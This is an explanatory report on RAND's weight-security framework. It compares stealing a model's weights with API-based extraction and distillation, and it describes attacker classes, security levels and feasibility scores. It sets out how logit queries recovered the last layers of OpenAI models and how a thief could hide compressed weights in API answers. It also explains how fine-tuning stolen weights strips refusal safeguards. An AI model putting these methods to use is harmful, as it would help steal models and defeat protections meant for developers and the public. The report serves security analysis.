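# How RAND and other weight-security writers compare API extraction with stealing a model's weights

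## What RAND set out to protect, and against whom

A large language model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they encode what the model can do. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Others keep them private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send queries and receive answers without having the weights. These are called closed models.

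A closed model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a 1-terabyte file on servers in the developer's data center. When a customer sends a question through the API, a server runs it through the weights and returns perhaps a few kilobytes of text. After a million questions, the customer has a large collection of questions and answers but no copy of the file.

An attacker who wants the model itself can steal its weights or use API extraction. In weight theft, a network intruder or an employee with access copies the terabyte file out without authorization, and the copy is identical to the original. API extraction works from the model's answers and covers two methods. In model extraction, the attacker infers some or all of the actual weights from many answers, each of which carries a little information about them. Complete model extraction would recover all 500 billion weights.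 In distillation, the attacker trains another model on the answers until it behaves like the first. The new model has its own weights and may be much smaller.

Developers also distill their own models, for instance to make them cheaper to run, so the term alone doesn't imply wrongdoing. Adversarial distillation is distillation at scale through access the developer has not authorized.

### The 2024 report and its method

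Later security writers borrow their framework from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report published in May 2024 by RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California. Lead author Sella Nevo wrote it with four RAND colleagues, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott, and with Dan Lahav, who worked at the security company Pattern Labs.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their concluding chapter). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models at the time, and eight of them worked in security. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. They also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and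 press coverage.

RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, each a distinct method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Most have little to do with AI itself, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribery, wiretapping and armed break-ins. The list also has a small group of AI-specific vectors, which includes model extraction and distillation. RAND included a vector only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if several experts testified to uses that never became public, or if a majority of the experts who commented considered it "nascent but likely". RAND relied on that last, weaker test for several of the AI-specific vectors.

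The experts then estimated how feasible each vector is for attackers of different strength, first individually and later in workshops where they could debate their estimates. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if other steps remain. A score of 4 for bribery therefore means a 60 to 80 percent chance that a bribe provides such help, not that it delivers the weights by itself.

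These numbers are structured expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" because some of the feedback came as ranges or remarks that couldn't be averaged. The experts also disagreed more about strong attackers than about weak ones, which is unfortunate because the expensive decisions concern strong attackers.

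### Why the weights

RAND concentrates on model weights for two reasons. First, weights are the product of the costly computing power, data, and methods that go into training. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Second, a thief who has the file doesn't have to assemble those inputs again and needs little more than the hardware to run it.

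The other reason is that the weight file is easier to guard than the architecture or the training data. A model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them. Most people who work with a model need to run it but don't need free access to the weights themselves, so a developer can put the file behind an interface that resists copying. The file's size also helps. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study with input from 21 security experts, also points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation.

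*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND report, applies the 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build models. Participants in the report's workshop said that some of the field's most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A model's weights could not leak through a similar accident, because they can consist of 500 billion numbers.

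The argument from size is weaker for API extraction. A terabyte is hard to move unnoticed, but answers are small, and sending them out is the developer's business. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a weights file for weeks does little, on its own, to stop a customer who collects text over time. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be available online, typically through an API, and that a developer can therefore isolate them only to a limited degree.

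### What is in scope

The report covers only one kind of risk to frontier models, the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of their weights. Only "mimicry" clearly covers distillation, since a distilled model imitates the original's behaviour but contains none of its weights.

RAND excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, along with tampering with a model, keeping it available, and planning for the aftermath of a theft. It also excludes the secrecy of architecture, training data and source code. RAND calls all of these important but leaves them to others. It also sets aside models whose weights are already public, because guarding one copy then achieves nothing.

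Mimicry can be hard to distinguish from API misuse, because a person may distill the 1-terabyte model with a paid account, through an API that works exactly as its developer intended. The most sensible reading is that the report distinguishes them by the person's goal. It would then cover a customer who gathers answers to build a substitute for the weights, but not one who misuses the API by asking the model for help with a crime.

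### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, so *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection RAND judges necessary to thwart operations of that class.

| Class | People, time and budget | Typical attackers | Level | One typical measure |
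|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 | Multifactor authentication |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
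| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 | A completely isolated network for weights, except in production use |

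Each budget covers a single operation and excludes the resources the attacker already has, so the upper classes are stronger than the dollar figures suggest. An OC4 or OC5 operation can draw on state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications, and a state that has already paid for its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 represents the handful of operations those powers care about most.

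OC3 is unusual because it combines well-equipped outsiders with insiders who may have almost no budget. A senior researcher who decides to steal the weights has far fewer resources than a criminal syndicate but may already have access to the systems that hold them. RAND groups the two because robust defence against either takes about the same investment, though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 therefore includes measures against both, whereas a company at SL2 has, by definition, not planned for a disloyal employee.

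The feasibility scores connect the OC and SL scales. A defence against an attack vector first appears in the benchmark at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from leaked signals such as radio emissions or power use, score 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, and the first protections against them appear at SL4. RAND used this rule as a starting point, then adjusted the benchmarks in further rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

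The SL4 measure in the table shows how the weights' size can help the defender. If the hardware around the storage system lets out one megabyte per second, the terabyte needs more than eleven days to leave, and someone may notice. The interviewed experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work. They disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. A few held that the SL3 benchmark would already stop any attacker, while some claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement, saying that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND offers the levels for calibration and says explicitly that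 they are not a complete standard.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community, and that developing and deploying the critical measures might take about five years. The main difficulty was protecting models that interact with the internet. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend such a system against a determined and capable state.

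Lead author Nevo returned to the subject in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Nevo still found no facility that could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states. The essay proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones.

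By August 2026 RAND had become more optimistic about that narrower task. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but it is still a proposal, and RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping next.

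The people trying to bring whole AI laboratories to SL5 sound more cautious. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. They adopt RAND's description of OC5 and aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. They list many gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on a secure area in a separate processor, and commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. They also do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that current best practice at frontier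 developers falls short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post by an outside commentator, estimates that these companies are at roughly SL3.

The two positions of 2026 are compatible because they concern different tasks. A sealed building that runs a finished model is much easier to secure than a laboratory where hundreds of people train, modify and study models every day. Neither plan covers the 1-terabyte model that anyone can pay to query over the internet, because RAND's facility restricts outside connections and the task force's network has none. Nothing published in 2026 overturns the 2024 conclusion about that kind of model.

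The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues widens the list of critical assets to include a model's outputs as well as its weights, because an adversary could use the outputs to distill or reverse engineer the model.

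## How RAND rates extraction and distillation

Model extraction and distillation are two of the five AI-specific attacks among RAND's 38 vectors. The other three run hostile code on the developer's systems, for example through flaws in machine-learning software. Extraction and distillation need no break-in, and RAND describes them as the AI-specific attacks that most directly give access to the weights "or a functional equivalent", meaning different weights that do the same work.

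RAND also warns that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights. A developer may guard its servers, buildings and staff well and still lose the model through extraction or distillation. The report therefore doesn't support the claim that copying from outputs is harmless, though it shows that experts in 2024 considered it difficult.

### The scores

On RAND's scale from 1 (least feasible) to 5, Nevo and colleagues scored the two API attacks much lower than older methods such as bribery.

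| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A criminal group (OC3) would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of succeeding with distillation, a 60 to 80 percent chance with bribery, and a more than 80 percent chance with social engineering, which means tricking employees into handing over passwords or access. Extraction is among the hardest attacks in the table, with the same scores as breaking into tamper-resistant hardware. Only a military takeover and planting a backdoor in security products score lower.

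The scores assume a target at SL1, and RAND adds checks of API traffic for signs of copying only at SL3. The experts therefore thought extraction would usually fail even if nobody was looking for it.

Each score also covers only a single operation, so the chance of at least one success can be high over many attempts even when the score is low. If three state operations each had an independent 30 percent chance of distilling a model, the chance of at least one success would be about 66 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because operations against the same API face the same obstacles.

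Comparing the rows too closely can also mislead, because successful extraction would give the attacker the weights, while a successful bribe may only bring the attacker closer to them. The gap between a 4 for bribery and a 1 for extraction therefore exaggerates how much more likely bribery is to get the attacker the model.

RAND doesn't say how closely a distilled model must match the original to count as a success. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), RAND's lead author said that many open models are distilled from closed ones, in some cases through ordinary APIs. A score of 1 for a professional hacker with $10,000 looks too low if those models count as successes, but reasonable if only a near-equal of a frontier model counts.

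RAND put an asterisk beside both vectors to mark attacks whose nature "could change very rapidly". The other AI-specific vectors have the same mark, as do social engineering and password cracking.

The experts' opinions on extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Most agreed that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was large, which RAND says should worry anyone who wants assurances about security. The 3 for OC5 may therefore be a midpoint between two camps, and perhaps few experts would have chosen it. The 1s for weaker attackers are more informative, because the average could hardly be so low if many of the experts who gave numbers had thought extraction easy for everyone.

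### From scores to defences

RAND's rule is that defences begin where scores rise above 1. Distillation scores 2 for OC3, so defences against it should start at SL3. Extraction doesn't reach 2 until OC4, so defences against it should start at SL4. Under this rule, a company that worries about criminals and disloyal employees but not about states would need no defence against extraction.

RAND's measures don't fully follow the rule. At SL3, the developer monitors queries and blocks those that look like attempts at distillation or "model inversion", which here most likely means extraction. The monitoring combines each customer's queries over many short sessions, and also looks at all customers together to catch an attacker who spreads the work over many fake accounts. If the system detects distillation, it refuses to answer and, in severe cases, suspends the account.

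SL3 also limits how fast a single account can query the model. RAND justifies this by the threat of extraction, and estimates that even at 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, extracting all the weights would probably take months. This is a large underestimate for one account that receives only text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so extracting the 8 trillion bits of a 1-terabyte model would take about 150 years. With 1,000 accounts it would take about eight weeks, so a per-account limit is of little use unless the developer can also spot accounts that work together.

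In practice, defences against extraction start one level earlier than the rule implies. This makes sense because the same monitoring can catch both attacks.

SL4 adds output reconstruction, in which the developer makes small random changes to the model's outputs while trying to keep them useful. For example, the developer can add noise to the token probabilities that some APIs return. Noise makes it harder to calculate weights precisely, but it probably does less against distillation, since a new model can learn from slightly altered text.

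At SL5, the time the model takes to answer must not depend on the values of its weights, so an attacker can't learn anything about the weights by measuring response times. This requirement doesn't cover the content of the answers.

RAND considers rate limits, output reconstruction and constant response times less reliable than most of its other measures, and it expected its advice on them to change quickly. One of its SL3 suggestions is a public interface that accepts only text and returns only tokens "or logits", the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. This suggestion already looks doubtful, because researchers used logits in 2024 to extract part of OpenAI's models.

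The best protections for the weight file don't solve extraction or distillation either. RAND's experts almost unanimously supported confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that runs only approved code. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that confidential computing leaves distillation and extraction "simply unaddressed". The approved code still answers queries, and both attacks need only those answers. For SL5, RAND proposes sealed devices that hold the weights and never release them, but it still lists how to prevent extraction through the model's answers as an open question.

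### Whether answers can reveal a whole model

Some of the experts told RAND's team that full extraction is mathematically impossible. Their best argument is that an attacker may see too little information to determine the weights. A message of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. If a model's weights contain 10 trillion bits and an attacker has seen only 1 billion bits of answers, a vast number of different weight files would fit those answers, and the attacker would have no way to tell which one is right.

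Nevo calls this the strongest argument against extraction but replies that the attacker may need fewer bits than it assumes and may be able to collect more. Models still work reasonably well when each weight has 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts 10 trillion bits to 2.5 trillion. Many frontier models also consist partly of sub-networks called experts and use only some of them for any given input. If a model has eight experts and the attacker needs only one, about 310 billion bits remain.

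Nevo points out that ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users in 2024 and that a typical response was thousands of bits long, which makes at least 100 billion bits a day. An attacker who posed as millions of users and received a tenth of this output would collect 310 billion bits in about a month. Nevo's own estimate is "just a couple of months". An intruder on the company's internal network might collect the data faster, even without access to the weights, because the company may monitor internal queries less.

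Money would not be the main obstacle. As plain text, 310 billion bits is roughly 10 billion tokens. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so generating them would cost under $50,000. API customers pay more than the running cost, but even ten times that cost would fit within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation.

The weakest step in Nevo's calculation is the division by eight. In common designs, the sub-networks are only parts of certain layers and share the rest of the model, and successive tokens may pass through different sub-networks. A single sub-network is therefore not a working smaller model. RAND's report is a little more careful, saying that a portion of the weights, such as 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume 4-bit weights and to treat a model's effective size as at most a tenth of its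 file size.

The compression step, by contrast, now looks too modest. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model's weights if they repaired the model afterwards with more training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After the repair, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower than before compression. The repair used about 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent as many as the original training.

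Brown and colleagues conclude that models can be compressed 16-fold or more with little loss. They also suggest that larger models compress better, although their evidence for this is mainly how accurately they could reconstruct the weights, not how well the repaired models performed. At 16-fold, 10 trillion bits shrink to 625 billion without using the sub-networks. Nevo's attacker could collect that much output in about two months.

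However, Brown and colleagues studied weight theft. In their scenario, a thief who has already broken into the server compresses the weights there and hides pieces of the compressed file in the answers sent to fake accounts, so every hidden bit is part of the weights. An outside customer has no file to compress and no control over what the answers reveal.

Full extraction requires enough bits of output, but that isn't sufficient, because most of the bits in an answer carry little information about the weights. The question, the rules of grammar and common knowledge already determine much of the text, and many different models would have written nearly the same thing. The attacker would probably need far more output than the calculated amount.

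The attacker would also need a way to infer hundreds of billions of unknown numbers from the answers, and those numbers interact through many layers of calculation. And the developer would have to overlook millions of fake customers, which Nevo admits is a big assumption. The calculation refutes the claim that extraction is mathematically impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone can do it.

The information argument mostly doesn't apply to distillation, because distillation doesn't have to recover the original weights. A new model can start from weights that another developer has published, so the original model's answers only have to supply what the new model lacks.

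### What researchers have extracted

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) had the clearest success against commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary API.

Their attack works because a language model's hidden state is much shorter than its vocabulary. The hidden state is the list of internal numbers that the model computes from each prompt. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, the hidden state has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the 32,000 logits can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. Once an attacker has collected the logits for enough different prompts, every new set is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can work out the length of the hidden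 state from how many prompts this takes, and that length indicates roughly how large the model is.

The attacker can then use standard linear algebra to recover the layer's true matrix W, but only as W·G, where G is an unknown square matrix. For a typical language model, no number of queries can remove this ambiguity completely, because different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs.

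Commercial APIs didn't return complete sets of logits, but Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct them from APIs that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers adjust the odds of chosen ones. They recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. They learned the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state for under $200 and estimated that recovering its entire last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

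The experiment proved that a commercial API can leak exact weights, but the last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, that layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the total. RAND doubts that even 1 percent of a model's weights would be of much use to a thief.

The last layer is also the easiest to reach, because almost nothing separates it from the output. Earlier researchers recovered whole networks, but only small ones of a simpler type. Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods don't scale to commercial language models, which are far larger and whose APIs return numbers with limited precision. The methods also can't handle several standard components of modern models, and they rely on tiny changes to the input, which are impractical when the input consists of whole tokens.

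Brown and colleagues' 2026 review of this research gave two examples of exact extraction, a simple classifier from 2016 and the single layer from 2024. In 2024, Nevo knew of no full extraction of a frontier model but was not very reassured, because academics publish their attacks while a successful thief would have good reason not to.

Nevo also expects the methods to improve, and points to the history of mobile phones. A GSM phone proved its identity by using a secret key on its SIM card to answer challenges from the network. The card's algorithm was supposed to make it impossible to work out the key from the answers, but researchers did so with 50,000 to 70,000 queries. SIM makers responded with cards that disabled themselves after too many queries, but a few years later eight queries were enough. Nobody designed neural networks to hide their weights, so Nevo guesses that they hide them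 less well than such algorithms hide their keys.

The analogy works only up to a point. A GSM key has 128 bits, so eight answers can contain it. A large model's weights contain hundreds of billions of bits even after heavy compression, and no discovery could let an attacker recover them from eight ordinary answers. GSM's algorithm also failed, while other cryptographic algorithms have withstood decades of attack. On the other hand, a model with slightly wrong weights may work well, while a phone key with one wrong digit is useless.

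The GSM case is more relevant to how fast a new attack can spread. Once the weakness was public, anyone could buy a device that extracted the key from a borrowed SIM card in 30 seconds. If someone published an equally practical method for language models, amateurs and criminals could use it too. RAND's scores of 1 for extraction by OC1 to OC3 would then be out of date, and under its rule, defences would be needed at levels well below SL4.

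## What stolen weights give an attacker

The case for guarding weights before anything else rests on four premises. A thief gets the whole capability without paying for training, escapes the developer's monitoring, can fine-tune the model freely, and can remove its safeguards. Nevo gave all four in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024, and concluded that almost nothing would then stop the thief from abusing the model. RAND's 2024 report gives a briefer version. Neither source says that API extraction is harmless, so the premises are best read as claims about theft alone.

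### Capability without the training bill

Nevo estimates that stealing the weights saves an attacker hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and still more if one counts talent and infrastructure. The thief then pays only for inference (running the trained model), which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens. (The report converts this to $0.0065 "per word", evidently meaning per thousand words.) The thief also needs the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the weights might reveal, and some people who know machine learning. Nevo considers these requirements fairly minor.

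RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per 1,000 tokens is a small expense when a model only answers questions. But models now also work as agents, which plan a job, use software, read the results and carry on for minutes or hours, and a single job can take a huge number of tokens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The output price is eight times RAND's figure. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task in the benchmarking firm's tests. At RAND's rate, $26.54 would have paid for about 5 million tokens. The model read roughly 100 tokens for every one it wrote, presumably because agents keep rereading files and their own earlier work.

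Heavy users spend much more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of computing a day on agents by mid-August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices, though the two figures may not be comparable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 a day for 250 working days, the total would be $600 million a year, more than twice the estimated cost of training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra together. A thief using a stolen model at that scale would avoid paying the developer's profit margin but would still need the chips and electricity.

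In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) challenges the premise that stolen weights give an attacker a large advantage. Ord imagines that training levels off at about the standard of GPT-5, while the computing power used for each task grows a hundredfold. Running costs would then far exceed all other costs, so free weights would save a large-scale user relatively little. The same chips could also run only a hundredth as many copies of the model.

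Ord also points out that someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't need to run the model at scale. A more hopeful forum post from January 2025, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, predicts that terrorist groups will struggle to pay for much output. Prices in 2026 support Ord's view. A thousand tasks at $26.54 each cost less than $27,000, a small part of the $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 operation. Eight recent data-center chips can together hold a 1-terabyte model. A destructive project might need far more than a thousand tasks, but running costs alone would stop a well-funded criminal group only if the project were enormous.

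Ord's scenario also hasn't fully happened. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) lists prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens. The improved November version costs 20 percent less per token, so better performance doesn't always come with a higher price per token. If developers do rely more on long computation than on larger models, the weight files would be smaller and easier to smuggle out, as the January 2025 post points out.

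A thief who copies only a model's weights gets slightly less than the whole system and has to rebuild the scaffolding and harnesses, the software that gives the model tools and organizes its work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this software among the techniques that improve a model's output.

### Escape from monitoring and bans

A developer can log an API customer's queries, refuse some of them and close the account, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy running on someone else's servers.

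Anthropic's 2026 models show how much can depend on controls of this kind. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. It offered Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and it now asks organizations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research to go through verification programs. A thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos's, and could leave out the rerouting because it takes place outside the model.

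A sceptic can answer that API monitoring has never kept out every malicious user. Less than a month after GPT-4's launch, someone used it to run ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, so the agent must have worked through the company's service. It didn't get far, but Nevo attributes that to AI agents being bad at complex strategy at the time, not to monitoring.

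But monitoring can be useful even if it doesn't catch everyone at the first attempt. A developer that notices a new kind of abuse can ban the account and change the filters for all its customers. The developer can't change a stolen copy, and the thief can pass it on. RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked and couldn't be recalled. The clearer case is Meta's Llama, which leaked in 2023. Nevo doesn't regard it as a major security event, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. Still, Meta couldn't cut off access to the leaked copies, as a developer can by banning an account.

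### Freedom to fine-tune

Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a company's code, a language or a kind of laboratory work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that someone with a frontier model's weights can fine-tune it without doing any research and development of their own. They also say that techniques applied after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities considerably at low cost. Brown and colleagues, for example, repaired a compressed model with only a tiny fraction of the original training.

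An attacker who steals a model's weights can fine-tune the model without the developer's oversight. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but the customer has to hand over the training examples, which the developer can reject, and the resulting model stays on the developer's servers. Models with published weights can be fine-tuned without these restrictions, so the thief's gain depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best published one. If the gap is small, there is little reason to risk the theft.

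A thief who can fine-tune stolen weights without restriction may still be unable to afford some kinds of fine-tuning. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, as for the first stage of training its Grok 4 model. Few thieves could afford to repeat that, but they wouldn't need to, because the stolen weights already contain the results of that training. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to help a thief redirect a model than to make it much more capable overall.

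A thief can also distill the stolen model without facing rate limits or needing fake accounts, whereas an attacker who distills a model through its API doesn't get its weights.

### Safeguards that training can remove

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals depend on the same weights as the model's abilities, so anyone who can retrain the weights can weaken the refusals. Nevo says people learned this from the Llama leak. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with open-weight models, whose weights developers publish, and reports that earlier methods of making safeguards permanent had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. An API customer who can't alter the weights has to get round the refusals by other means.

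O'Brien and colleagues propose a different defence, which is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. This is also the best objection to the premise, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects and left their performance on unrelated ones about the same. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than earlier defences.

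The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also small. A model with 500 billion weights is about 70 times as large and might work out some of the missing knowledge from the science left in its training data. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove specialized papers on pathogens, but a model's skill at hacking comes partly from ordinary programming, which no developer would want to filter out. Anthropic warned at Fable 5's launch that the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage without safeguards, and those abilities are already in the weights.

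Filtering dangerous pathogens out of the training data would also make a model less useful to some of the biomedical researchers to whom Anthropic offers Mythos. The company could train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for approved customers, but it would pay for two training runs and still have to guard the unfiltered weights. Filtering may well reduce the biological knowledge a thief could get from a frontier model's weights, but it is unlikely to make their theft harmless.

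### Whether a stolen model soon ages

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stealing a model's weights matters much if a better model will replace it within months. Nevo replied that it depends on what the defender fears.

An attacker who wants to cause harm needs to steal only one dangerous model, because a model that can help someone kill large numbers of people can still do so after its developer releases a better one. Nevo worries most about this case.

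A stolen model's age does matter in competition between states, because the best models keep improving. Nevo accepts this but says that a theft could still put the attacker years ahead of where it would have been. Figures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest how fast the advantage might shrink. Better algorithms have roughly tripled what developers can get from the same computing power each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, they multiply "effective compute" by about 15 a year, so a model stolen today would have about a fifteenth of the effective compute of the best model a year from now. That doesn't make it a fifteenth as useful, and Ord thinks that the growth in training compute has slowed since 2024. A state that wanted to stay level would still have to keep stealing models or learn to build its own. It would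 also need enough chips, since a rival with more of them could get more work out of the same weights.

Nevo's distinction does not account for a time limit on the misuse case. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) observes that a capability usually gets cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it. Hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors can afford it over time. Export controls and restrictions on cloud computing can delay this but may not prevent it permanently. Sytsma recommends using the delay to guard the other inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, which for a biological weapon might include synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment.

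Someone who stole the weights would get the capability without waiting for its price to fall. Sytsma's argument is therefore a reason to guard weights, but only while the capability is scarce. Once someone publishes an equally dangerous model, guarding the original no longer does much to prevent misuse.

### Weights compared with know-how

The difference between misuse and competition also helps explain why RAND's researchers returned to the subject with a report on algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a frontier model's weight file gives an attacker "immediate, deployable capability". An insight, such as a better training method, gives a "generative advantage", because the attacker can apply it to every later model.

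The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Someone who stole the method before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have improved any language model they were able to train, and then its successors. This is why the report calls some insights "more strategically valuable than any single model".

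How much an attacker gains depends on whether it has the computing power, data and engineers to use what it steals. A criminal group could do little with a training recipe except sell it, but might do a lot of damage with a finished model. A state with large data centers might prefer the recipe. Protecting weights therefore deserves priority if the main concern is misuse, but the case is less clear if it is a long technological race.

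Weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so the report's security levels for insights build on suitable protection for the weights. The levels for the two assets can still differ. A developer that thinks its weights are the more likely target might choose level 4 for them and level 2 for its insights. The report's 44 attack vectors include model extraction but not distillation, which makes sense because a distiller can imitate a model's behaviour without learning how its developer produced it. Outsiders can still infer some ideas from a product, such as the general concept of a reasoning model.

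Dean (2025) had made a similar split over a year earlier in *Security Forecast*, part of *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop until the end of 2027. Dean gives weights and secrets separate versions of RAND's five security levels. To reach a given level for weights, a company must be 95 percent likely to stop the matching class of attacker from stealing them within two months. For secrets, it must leak no more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month.

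Dean expects secrets to be much harder to protect than weights. About 1,000 employees at a leading company have relatively broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce some from memory, and a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal something important. Dean also says that 2 terabytes of weights are roughly a million times larger than 1 kilobyte of secrets. The ratio is actually about two billion, which strengthens the point.

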